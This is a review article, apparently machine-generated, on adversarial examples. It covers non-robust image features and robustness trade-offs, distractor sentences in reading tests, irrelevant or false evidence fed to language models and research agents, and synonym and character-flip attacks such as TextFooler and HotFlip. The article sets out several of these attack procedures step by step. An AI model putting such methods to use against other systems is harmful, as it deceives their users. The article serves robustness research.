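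$$\| g(x_r) - g(x) \|_2 .$$

The resulting image $x_r$ produces nearly the same values in the robust network as $x$ does, and it is given the label of $x$. Anything left over from the starting image has no systematic relation to that label. The researchers then train a new network on these "robustified" images in the ordinary way, with no adversary. As a control, they repeat the procedure using $g$ from an ordinary network.

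The new network was fairly accurate and partly robust on normal test images, while the control network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that fragility is at least partly a property of the dataset, because changing only the data had reduced it.

Later tests support a weaker version of this conclusion. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with limits on how much each pixel could change.

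| Training method and images | Standard accuracy | Adversarial accuracy, 3/255 | Adversarial accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Ordinary training, robustified images | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary training, control images | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

Training on robustified images protected networks against very small changes, but not against changes at the usual limit of 8/255. Li, Wang and colleagues had already found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) that a network trained on such images kept only about 12 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. They took this as a sign that fragility does not come from the data alone.

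Crawford and colleagues have a different explanation: the fragile features come back. They applied the same image-making procedure to the network trained on robustified images, to see which features it used. The pictures looked much more like the control images than like the robustified ones. A robust feature such as the outline of an animal may consist of many fragile patterns, and a new network can learn those patterns instead of the outline. If so, a dataset cannot fully determine which features a network will use.

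### A training set that looks mislabelled

The second experiment is the better known, because its result is so hard to believe at first. Ilyas and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target label for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule. For example, the rule may turn every "cat" into "deer".
3. Alter the image very slightly so that the classifier gives it the target label.
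4. Record the target label as the correct one.
5. Train a new classifier on these images and labels only, and test it on ordinary images with their true labels.

The labels in the new training set look wrong to a person, but a classifier trained on it got 63.3 percent of the ordinary test images right when the targets were random, and 43.7 percent when they followed a fixed rule. Guessing would give 10 percent, and normal training gave 95.3 percent. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9 and 64.4 percent, compared with 96.6 percent for normal training.

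With random targets, the visible content of a picture is unrelated to its label, so the tiny alterations must supply most of the information a network learns from. With fixed targets, every picture that looks like a cat has the label "deer", so a classifier that learned from the visible cat would call the cats in the test set deer. Its 43.7 percent accuracy must therefore come from patterns that the alterations added. These patterns also occur in unaltered images of the target class, so they help the classifier label ordinary test images.

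Other groups have found the same effect. Crawford and colleagues report 62.0 percent accuracy with random targets and 33.4 percent with fixed ones. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, used random targets on five collections of medical images. Their classifiers reached 59.24 percent accuracy on tissue slides (11 percent by guessing) and 81.62 percent on a pneumonia task (50 percent by guessing).

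The random-target results may overstate the case, though. In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, with replies. In one, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the alterations might also carry faint traces of robust features. For example, an attack might make an image very slightly furrier whenever the target is "cat". Fur had no relation to the random labels before the attack, so a network could learn from even a faint trace if it were consistent.

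To measure this leakage, Goh took ten features from a linear classifier that was provably robust to small changes and trained a linear model on those features alone. With random targets, the model scored 23.5 percent on ordinary test images. The proper comparison is the 63.3 percent total for CIFAR-10, not the 88 percent Goh cites, which is for the reduced ImageNet. More complex robust features might explain more of the total. With fixed targets, the model scored 6.81 percent, which is worse than guessing, so there was no sign of leakage. The 43.7 percent total for fixed targets is therefore stronger evidence than the 63.3 percent, although it is lower. Mouton and colleagues used only random targets, so some of their accuracy may come from leakage.

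In another comment, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned whether the alterations were needed at all. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, so that it still made many mistakes. Wallace then trained a new network only on the 18,768 unaltered training images that the first network got wrong, using its wrong answers as labels. The new network classified 49.7 percent of the test images correctly. Wallace concluded that both this experiment and the one with altered images are cases of distillation, in which one network's answers pass on what it has learned to another.

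In the original group's reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that the second network learns the features of the first, and said this was their hypothesis too. A half-trained network might label a horse on grass as a frog because frogs often appear on green backgrounds. A second network can then learn from this mistake that green suggests "frog", which is often true. However, Wallace's result shows that a high score on such a test does not by itself prove that the useful patterns are invisible to people, since people can see green grass. In the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, the evidence that the patterns are invisible comes from the small limit on the alterations.

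### Transfer and attacks that do not transfer

If the fragile patterns belong to the data, then networks trained separately on the same task should learn many of the same ones. An image altered to reverse those patterns will fool all of these networks. This would help explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw altered images transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea by training five network designs on the fixed-target images, which they had made using the ResNet-50 design. The better a design then did on ordinary test images, the more often attacks on the ResNet-50 also fooled a normally trained network of that design. This is what one would expect if learning from the altered images and being fooled by them both depend on shared features, though five designs is a small sample.

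In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) made adversarial examples without using predictive but fragile features. A standard attack that makes a network label a dog as a plane may make the picture slightly bluer. Planes usually appear against the sky, so blueness helps identify real planes. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks and searched for changes that fooled the target network while the other ten still gave the right answer. These changes fooled the target network 98.6 percent of the time, almost as often as the standard attack (99.6 percent). But they fooled a newly trained network into giving the same wrong label only 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for the standard attack.

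They also failed to teach a network to classify ordinary images. Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment with both types of attack and the usual limit of 8/255. A network trained on the standard adversarial images got 23.7 percent of ordinary test images right, while one trained on the new type got 2.5 percent. The second network had learned from the visible content instead, and gave the shifted label ("deer" for a cat) to 75.9 percent of the test images.

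Nakkiran also built a task on which a network becomes fragile even though the data contain no fragile patterns. The images are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can separate black from white even if an adversary changes every pixel by 0.9. Once a deep network had memorised almost every wrong label, a change of 0.01 could fool it on nearly all test images. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data, before it had memorised the errors, so the fragility came from overfitting and the wrong labels.

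Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had not meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, despite the paper's title. They claimed that fixing a network's bugs will not eliminate adversarial examples while the data still contain useful but fragile patterns. They also noted that Nakkiran's examples fit their account of transfer, since a new network learned nothing from the images that did not transfer. This result also counts against Wallace's view, because Nakkiran's labels agreed with the first network's answers too but did not pass on what it had learned.

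In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues said that networks trained on fixed-target images follow the invisible patterns more than the visible content, but in Nakkiran's tests this depended on the attack. When he used a standard attack that limited the change to each pixel, 40.4 percent of the answers followed the visible content and 23.7 percent followed the invisible patterns. When he limited the overall size of the change instead, 27.3 percent followed the visible content and 33.2 percent followed the invisible patterns.

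Crawford and colleagues have since estimated how common each type of adversarial example is. For each network they attacked, they trained four more of the same design from different random starting points. They counted an altered image as using shared features if it also substantially changed the combined output of these four, and as a bug specific to the attacked network if it barely changed that output. With ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, 39.6 percent of successful attacks fell below their loosest threshold for a bug when changes were limited to 3/255, compared with 0.2 percent at 8/255. Bugs can be exploited with smaller changes, but when the limit is large enough, a standard attack almost always finds shared features.

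This seems to settle much of the dispute between Nakkiran and the MIT group. But the method assumes that whatever fools several networks is a feature of the data, and networks of the same design could also share a weakness that comes from the design.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition is a weakness of that type. A network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. The overlap causes little interference when only a few features are active. But an attacker can slightly activate many features at once, and the interference adds up until the network detects a feature that isn't there. On this view, training on mislabelled adversarial images works because the attacks contain mixtures of useful features.

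Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition causes fragility, using small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. Networks whose features overlapped more were more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced both the overlap and the vulnerability. In ResNet-18, a real image network, they could not control the overlap or measure it directly, and could show only that an indirect sign of it was weaker in robust versions of the network. The results from the artificial networks are good evidence that superposition can cause fragility, but nobody yet knows how much of the fragility of real networks it explains.

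### Fragile by whose standard?

Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon". They mean that people choose the perturbation set to contain changes that make no difference to people. For a network trained only on images and labels, ears and a tail are no more natural a sign of "cat" than any other equally predictive pattern. A pattern that an attacker exploits to cause a wrong answer can still be a real regularity in the data. Annotation artifacts in language datasets also predict the recorded label without being what people meant the model to learn.

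Li and colleagues argue that predicting labels is too low a standard for calling a feature useful, because a meaningless mark added to every picture of a cat would meet it. They argue that a useful feature should also help with other ways of learning from images, and they tested three that need no labels: matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They trained networks by each method on images containing only robust or only non-robust features. They then measured how well a simple classifier could use what the networks had learned, as a fraction of the score with normal images.

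On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79.1% of the normal score under every training method. Non-robust features did well under supervised training, which uses labels, but kept only 30.7% under the worst of the other methods. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the minimums were 67.2% for robust features and 13.4% for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples transferred well between networks of different designs when both were trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when they had the same design.

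These findings narrow the feature account of transfer. Training on the same data is not enough for networks to share fragile patterns; they also have to learn in similar ways. The findings do not refute the original claim, because Ilyas and colleagues defined usefulness as correlation with the label, and a pattern can predict labels without helping to fill in a missing patch. But they do undermine the suggestion that non-robust features are as meaningful as robust ones and that people merely fail to see them.

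### Do real images force a choice between accuracy and robustness?

In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, the two classes overlap, so even the best possible classifier makes some mistakes. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether the classes in real datasets are that close together. For every image, they found the nearest one with a different label, measuring distance by the largest difference in any pixel.

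| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image with a different label | Smallest distance between training images with different labels | Usual limit on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. In every dataset, the distance between classes is at least three times the usual limit on how much an attack may change an image.

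Yang and colleagues then prove that a perfect classifier is possible when the classes are separated. Suppose that any two possible images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and that the classifier chooses the class containing the image nearest to its input. If an adversary moves an image by less than $r$, it remains within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the classifier still labels it correctly. They conclude that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification.

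The proof is sound, but it assumes access to every possible image of each class, and a training set contains only a sample. The measurements show that no test image lies very close to a training image of the wrong class, but not that the nearest training image of the right class is any closer. They therefore don't establish how to build a classifier that would work on new images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers all possible images, while they measured only actual ones.

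They blame current training methods for the remaining gap. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84 percent of the training images correctly but only 83.51 percent of the test images, while ordinary training reached 93.81 percent on the test images. Its adversarial accuracy was about 50 points lower on test images than on training images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting, helped somewhat. Adding it to the most robust training method they tried raised adversarial accuracy from 48.58 to 52.32 percent and standard accuracy from 84.46 to 84.69 percent, which was still nine points below ordinary training.

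Another possibility is that the classifiers are too simple. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, study classifiers that can draw any boundary between two classes. They prove that if the adversary can move inputs by $\epsilon$, the boundary of the most robust classifier stays within a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the best ordinary boundary, or within a constant times $\epsilon$ if that boundary is smooth. The two boundaries therefore converge as the adversary gets weaker.

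This does not contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, because Morris and colleagues assume that the density of examples varies continuously, whereas the reliable feature in the artificial task takes only two values. The constant in the result of Morris and colleagues also depends on the data, so the loss at any particular $\epsilon$ could still be large. They describe the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues as one about linear classifiers, but it covers classifiers of every kind.

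The amount of data needed is a more practical obstacle. For finite training sets, their proof requires a number of examples that grows like $\epsilon^{-kd}$, where $d$ is the number of input values and $k$ is between 1.5 and 3. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. With $\epsilon$ at 8/255 and the smallest $k$, the formula gives a number with more than 6,900 digits. Real images may require far fewer examples, because they vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

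In practice, robust models still tend to be less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a closely related design, and only two had higher standard accuracy than their counterparts, by about 0.4 percentage points each. For robustness to attacks that limit the change to each pixel, the average loss in standard accuracy was 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.47 on CIFAR-100.

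Adversarial training can be worth the loss of accuracy on ordinary images even when nobody is attacking the model. When Mouton and colleagues used it on tissue slides, accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 88.55 to 76.08 percent, but accuracy on images degraded by blur, noise, compression and similar faults rose from 24.89 to 45.78 percent. On retinal scans, accuracy fell from 82.90 to 72.60 percent on ordinary images and rose from 27.72 to 60.90 percent on degraded ones. The robust network did best on degraded images in four of the five collections, all except the pneumonia images. Mouton and colleagues did not train any of the networks specifically on degraded images. Doing so might have given the ordinary networks some of the same benefit with a smaller loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

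## Distracting sentences: the first major adaptation to reading tests

A tiny change to an image usually doesn't change the right answer, but readers can see any altered word in a text, and one word can reverse the meaning. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, cited the image experiments of Szegedy, Goodfellow and their colleagues and adapted the idea to SQuAD. They left the passage intact and added one sentence that seems to answer the question but does not.

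In one example, a leading system was asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. It correctly answered John Elway, who won that game at 38 according to the passage. The researchers then added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the passage, and the system answered "Jeff Dean".

### Oversensitive and overstable models

The closest textual counterpart of an imperceptible change to an image would be a paraphrase, which changes the words and keeps the meaning. But programs could not yet paraphrase reliably, and most edits to a sentence change its meaning. Jia and Liang therefore looked for overstability, in which a model ignores a change that matters. For example, an overstable model may treat "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as equivalent. This is the opposite of oversensitivity, in which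 a model reacts to a change that does not matter, as when a network labels a slightly altered photograph "ostrich".

The model looks oversensitive when one compares the whole passage before and after the addition, because it reacts to a sentence that should make no difference. Its overstability lies in matching the new sentence to the question despite the changed names and numbers that make the sentence irrelevant.

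The same model can have both weaknesses. In *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019) attribute this partly to the lists of numbers a network uses to represent words. "America" and "Canada" have similar lists, so a model may give the same answer to questions about either country. It may also miss that "1790s" and "nineties of the 18th century" mean the same thing, because their lists are very different. They complain that most repairs address only one of the weaknesses.

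### Two conditions on the adversary

A reading test item consists of a passage $p$, a question $q$ and a recorded answer $a$. Jia and Liang define an adversary $A$ as any function that turns such an item into a new one, with or without consulting the model $f$. The adversarial accuracy of the model is its average score on the new items:

$$\text{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{(p,q,a)\in D_{\text{test}}} v\big(A(p,q,a,f),\, f\big).$$

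Here $D_{\text{test}}$ is the test set and $v$ is the F1 score of the model's answer. The average includes items the model already got wrong, so it means little without the standard accuracy for comparison.

The adversary must produce items that people judge valid and that are close to the original. Adding a sentence keeps an item valid as long as the sentence does not contradict the right answer. Closeness is much vaguer, and Jia and Liang give no measure of it. Anyone can see the extra sentence, so they drop the requirement that people not notice the change. They put the sentence at the end because inserting it in the middle might separate a word such as "he" from the name it refers to.

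### Three ways to write a distractor

Their main method, AddSent, has four steps. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" it works as follows:

1. A program changes the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites and swaps names and numbers for similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
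2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, from a list with one entry for each of 26 types. Here it picks "Central Park".
3. About 50 grammatical rules combine the changed question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five online workers each correct the sentence independently, and three others throw out versions that are ungrammatical or contradict the right answer. The program tries the remaining versions on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

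Only the final choice of sentence requires access to the model. AddOneSent skips this step and adds one of the approved sentences at random, so the test items are the same for every model.

AddAny ignores grammar. It starts with ten random common words and goes through the positions one at a time. At each position it tries 20 more common words and every word of the question, and keeps whichever most lowers the model's expected F1 score, calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. This can take thousands of queries per item. A variant called AddCommon uses only common words, so it can't simply copy the question.

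Jia and Liang tested all four methods on two systems of the time, BiDAF and Match-LSTM, using a single model and an ensemble of several copies for each. They then tested the two sentence-based methods on twelve other published models that they had not used when developing the methods. The AddOneSent averages below come from their scores for individual models.

| Items (1,000 from SQuAD) | Average F1 of four models | Average F1 of sixteen models | F1 of people |
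|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.7 | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| AddOneSent | 43.4 | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| AddSent | 31.3 | 36.4 | 79.5 |
| AddCommon | 46.1 | not tested | not tested |
| AddAny | 6.7 | not tested | not tested |

Human scores fall by 13.1 points on AddSent, mostly because the test counts the worst result over up to five versions of an item, and people make occasional slips whatever they read. If readers erred at random 5 percent of the time, they would make at least one error in five attempts about 23 percent of the time, even without a distractor. AddOneSent gives them one attempt, so its loss of 3.4 points is the fairer figure. The sixteen models lose 28.8 points on AddOneSent.

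Models and people also made different kinds of errors. When one of the four main models switched from a right answer to a wrong one on AddSent, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6 percent of the time, compared with 27.3 percent for people. In a check of 100 added sentences that had led the BiDAF ensemble to a wrong answer, only one contradicted the recorded answer, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

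Further analysis supports the idea that the models were matching words. Of the items on which the BiDAF ensemble withstood AddSent, 41.5 percent had a four-word run from the question in the original passage, compared with 21.0 percent of those on which it failed. When the passage had such a run, the right sentence shared enough words with the question to compete with the distractor. Failures were also less common on short questions, because changing one word of a short question leaves little overlap between it and the distractor.

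Sentences chosen to fool one model also worked fairly well on others. Those chosen to fool the single Match-LSTM lowered the BiDAF ensemble's F1 to 39.1, compared with 46.9 for approved sentences picked at random. AddAny's word strings transferred less well. Strings built to fool the BiDAF ensemble lowered its F1 to 2.7 but left the two Match-LSTM systems at about 50, so much of AddAny's effect came from peculiarities of the model under attack.

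### Retraining and the position of the sentence

To see whether a model could learn to ignore distractors, Jia and Liang ran the first three steps of AddSent on the training questions and trained BiDAF on both the original and altered items. Its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, and its score on unaltered items hardly changed. They then put the distractor at the start of the passage and used a different list of fake answers. On this version, the retrained model scored 39.2 and the original model 34.3. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject "Jeff Dean" and the other fake answers on the first list.

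Researchers who train image models on adversarial examples usually generate new ones as the model changes. Jia and Liang's methods were too slow for this, so their model trained on a fixed set of distractors with the same quirks throughout.

In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) removed the two quirks. Their method, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor at a random place and takes the fake answer from another SQuAD question with the same type of answer. They trained a stronger model related to BiDAF on three datasets. Examples with distractors made up a fifth of the second and third.

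| Training data | Unaltered | AddSent (at the end) | At the start | At a random place | At the start, other fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

Placement was the more important of the two changes. With random placement but the old list of fake answers, the model still scored 73.65 on the version in the last column, which was the hardest for the AddSent-trained model.

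Wang and Bansal attribute the original weakness to SQuAD, where the answer usually sits in a sentence that resembles the question, so a model is rarely penalised in training for relying on the resemblance. Their results support this, since better training data restored most of the lost performance with no change to the model. But all the test distractors still came from AddSent's rules for altering a question, so the scores do not measure how the model would handle other kinds of distractors.

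### Irrelevant facts in mathematics problems

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) cite Jia and Liang and apply a similar test to large language models. They started with 100 school mathematics problems that at least one of their methods had solved, and added one irrelevant sentence to each. For example, they added a fact about the age of Claire's father to a problem about the ages of Jessica and Claire. They checked by hand that the additions left the answers unchanged.

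An OpenAI model that wrote out its reasoning solved 95 percent of the original problems and 72.4 percent of the altered ones. It solved every altered version in the sample for only 6 of the 100 problems. Overlap mattered here too, with accuracy at 63.1 percent when the added sentence was on the topic of the problem and 80.7 percent when it was unrelated. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised overall accuracy on the altered problems to 77.8 percent, and taking the majority answer from 20 attempts raised it to 88.1 percent.

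*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) built on this work by adding distracting details that seem to require a calculation. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested, by more than 65 percent in the worst case. It also fell significantly for o1-preview, then one of the strongest models.

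Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models match patterns and do not reason formally. The kiwi problem is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Nearly every number in a school problem is there for a reason, so a solver may take the remark as a clumsy instruction to leave the small fruit out. A model capable of reasoning could also misread the question this way.

Adding more distractors makes models' reasoning worse, at least for models from early 2025. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated problems from diagrams showing which quantities depend on which, so they could add any number of irrelevant quantities without changing the solution. On problems with five reasoning steps, increasing the number of distractors from 1 to 15 lowered the share of fully correct solutions from 43 to 19 percent for Grok-3-Beta and from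 26 to 2 percent for GPT-4.1. A solution counted as fully correct only if every step was right. Accuracy on the final answer stayed higher, but all arithmetic was modulo 5, so a guess had a one in five chance of being right.

In the strongest reasoning models, the effect has almost gone. *QMFOL* tests whether models can draw logical conclusions when a problem contains up to 20 rules that have no bearing on the answer. *QMFOL* (2026) reports these accuracies on 576 problems for each condition:

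| Model | No distracting rules | 20 distracting rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.65% | 98.78% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 98.09% | 96.35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.94% | 76.56% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 68.06% | 54.69% |

Gemini's loss is five problems out of 576. The two rows for GPT-5.4 suggest that protection from distractors comes largely from working through the problem at length before answering. Smaller reasoning models are less protected. On mathematics problems in Bangla, *DAGGER* (2026) found that these models still lost 14 to 20 percentage points to distractors, even though they wrote about five times as much text as ordinary models.

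### Misleading passages in retrieved evidence

Many AI systems search for documents and pass them to a language model as evidence, so the model can receive an unhelpful passage that nobody planted. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) took 11 existing tests and added passages written to resemble each question. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 87.7 to 83.2 percent on competition mathematics, and from 84 to 33 percent on questions that require facts from several documents. DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern, losing 35 points on the mathematics and 7 on the document questions. Lee and colleagues filtered out passages that might help with the answer, but that filter does not ensure that the recorded answer is still right.

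That check matters because many current tests drop Jia and Liang's condition that the distractor must not contradict the right answer. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared distractors that meet this condition with ones that don't. For a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, one passage truthfully gives the figure for 2016, and another falsely gives that same figure for 2015. Both point to the same wrong multiple-choice option. Six open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) answered 959 such questions, and the researchers counted how often each passage led a model to switch to a wrong answer after answering correctly without any evidence.

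| Evidence shown | True passage about another case | False passage about the right case |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading passage alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| With the correct passage as well | 0.9% | 21.0% |

AddSent is closest to the bottom left cell, where the correct evidence is present and the distractor is about something else. The distractor almost never misleads the models there, even though they are fairly small (8 to 32 billion parameters) and the three with a reasoning mode ran with it switched off. However, they had an advantage over the 2017 systems, because the count includes only questions they could already answer correctly from memory.

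The false passage poses a different problem, because careful reading can't settle which of two contradictory passages to believe. The model has to rely on what it learned in training or on signs of reliability. Models chose the wrong option 38.1 percent of the time when the false passage came first, compared with 3.9 percent when the correct one did. Telling the models to use only applicable evidence roughly halved the errors caused by true passages shown alone, but mainly because the models declined to answer more often.

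False evidence still misleads much stronger models. Shah and Ozgur (2026) cite AddSent as a forerunner of *Synthetic Web*, for which they generated thousands of articles about invented people and events so that models could not answer from memory. When they put one false article at the top of the first search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 percent, although it could search without limit and several other articles supported the correct answer. It searched barely more than before (6.61 calls on average, against 6.45). In a small sample, the accuracy of people using the same search tool fell from 98 to 93 percent.

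Shah and Ozgur suspect that models rely on whatever ranks first, but they tested only the top position. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, varied the position and found that it made little difference. They gave false documents to agents that search repeatedly and write long reports. On average across two open-source agents, each paired with three language models, one false document raised the share of reports that endorsed its conclusion from 0 to 54.7 percent. Google's Gemini Deep Research endorsed the false conclusion in 27 percent of reports with one false document and 54 percent with three. Timing mattered far more than rank. A false document succeeded 85.5 percent of the time when it arrived just before the agent wrote its report, but 40.5 percent when it was present from the start.

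The agents could recognise the falsehoods. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five language models with search tools had all identified as misleading, and those five included the three models that powered the agents. In one of the agents, instructions to verify evidence and a claim-by-claim check of the finished report reduced endorsements from 60–76 percent to 15–62 percent, depending on the language model. The checker searched the same collection of documents as the agent, so it could find the false one again and accept it.

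## Changing words without changing meaning

Jia and Liang left the original passage intact because programs could not yet reword it reliably. Other researchers looked for edits to the existing words so slight that the recorded answer should stay the same. This is the most direct way to adapt the image experiments to text, and it tests for oversensitivity, whereas Jia and Liang tested for overstability. This approach requires a way to search possible edits and a way to tell whether an edit is small, and both are much harder to find for words than for pixels.

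### Gradients and discrete words

A network that processes text first looks up each word in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers called an embedding. One can calculate the gradient with respect to those numbers, but a small step along it usually produces numbers that don't match any word's embedding.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, replaced words in film reviews until their network's label changed. They chose each replacement by searching a dictionary of 10,000 words for the one that best matched the direction of the gradient. Replacing about 9 words per review, in reviews averaging 71 words, made the network misclassify all 2,000 reviews it had been trained on. But the search did not require replacements to preserve meaning, so it could reverse a reviewer's opinion.

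Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, represented each character as a list with a 1 for that character and a 0 for every other character in the alphabet. Replacing character $a$ with character $b$ changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x^{(a)}} .$$

One gradient calculation therefore ranks every possible replacement at every position. The estimate is rough, because a jump from 0 to 1 is far larger than the steps used on pixels. To find combinations of edits, the search kept the ten most promising versions of the text at each stage and recalculated the gradient for each. In one news item, replacing "mood" with "mooP" changed the label from "World" to "Sci/Tech", with 95 percent confidence.

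Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a character edit only if it did not produce another known word, so that readers would take it for a typing error. People's median accuracy was 87.49 percent on the original news items and 85.71 percent on the altered ones. Replacing whole words required stricter rules. The replacement had to have an embedding similar to the original word's and the same part of speech, and common function words could not be replaced. Under these rules, they found only 41 successful examples, or 2 percent of the sentences that the classifier had originally got right.

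Also in 2017, Belinkov and Bisk showed in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* that misspellings could badly degrade translation even without a search for the most harmful ones. When they swapped two letters in every word of four letters or more, one system's translation score for French fell from 42.5 to 10.5. Real misspellings by people lowered it to 17.4.

Synonyms and paraphrases became prominent in 2018. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) used a genetic algorithm instead of gradients. The algorithm keeps a population of edited sentences and repeatedly varies the most successful ones. Also in 2018, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin derived general rewriting rules from machine-made paraphrases, according to *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019). Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler,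 a faster method of substituting synonyms that later studies have examined closely.

### TextFooler step by step

One of their examples is a sentence from a negative film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler needs only the model's answers and confidence scores, and works as follows:

1. It deletes each word in turn and queries the model. If confidence in "negative" were 0.90 with "contrived" and 0.60 without it, the importance of "contrived" would be 0.30. If a deletion changes the label, the program also adds the rise in confidence in the new label.
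2. It sorts the words by importance and skips function words such as "the".
3. For the most important word, it lists up to 50 near neighbours in a set of embeddings designed to put synonyms close together and opposites far apart.
4. It removes candidates that are a different part of speech.
5. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the old and new versions using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that represents a whole sentence as a list of numbers. Candidates below a set similarity are dropped.
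6. It queries the model with the rest. If any of them changes the label, it picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the word that most lowers the model's confidence in the right label and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

In the finished version, the characters are in "engineered circumstances" and "fully" estranged from reality, and the network under attack changes its answer. The results against BERT, on 1,000 items from each dataset, include these:

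| Dataset | Standard accuracy | Accuracy after TextFooler | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR (sentences from film reviews) | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
| SNLI (inference) | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% |

Which words are replaced matters a great deal, as the direction of a change does for images. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy on MR fell only to 68.3 percent. Attacks on BERT transferred weakly to other models on film reviews. Two older networks still correctly classified about 85 percent of the IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT. Transfer was stronger on SNLI, where other models got 55 to 58 percent right.

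TextAttack, an open-source library, made such methods easy to run and compare. It divides an attack into four parts that users can replace separately: a goal, a set of constraints, a way of changing the text and a search method. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* gives an example in which a model got 157 of 200 film reviews right, and the attack succeeded on 128 of those. A paper could report this as an attack success rate of 81.5 percent (128 of 157) or as an adversarial accuracy of 14.5 percent (29 of 200).

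### What replaced the pixel limit

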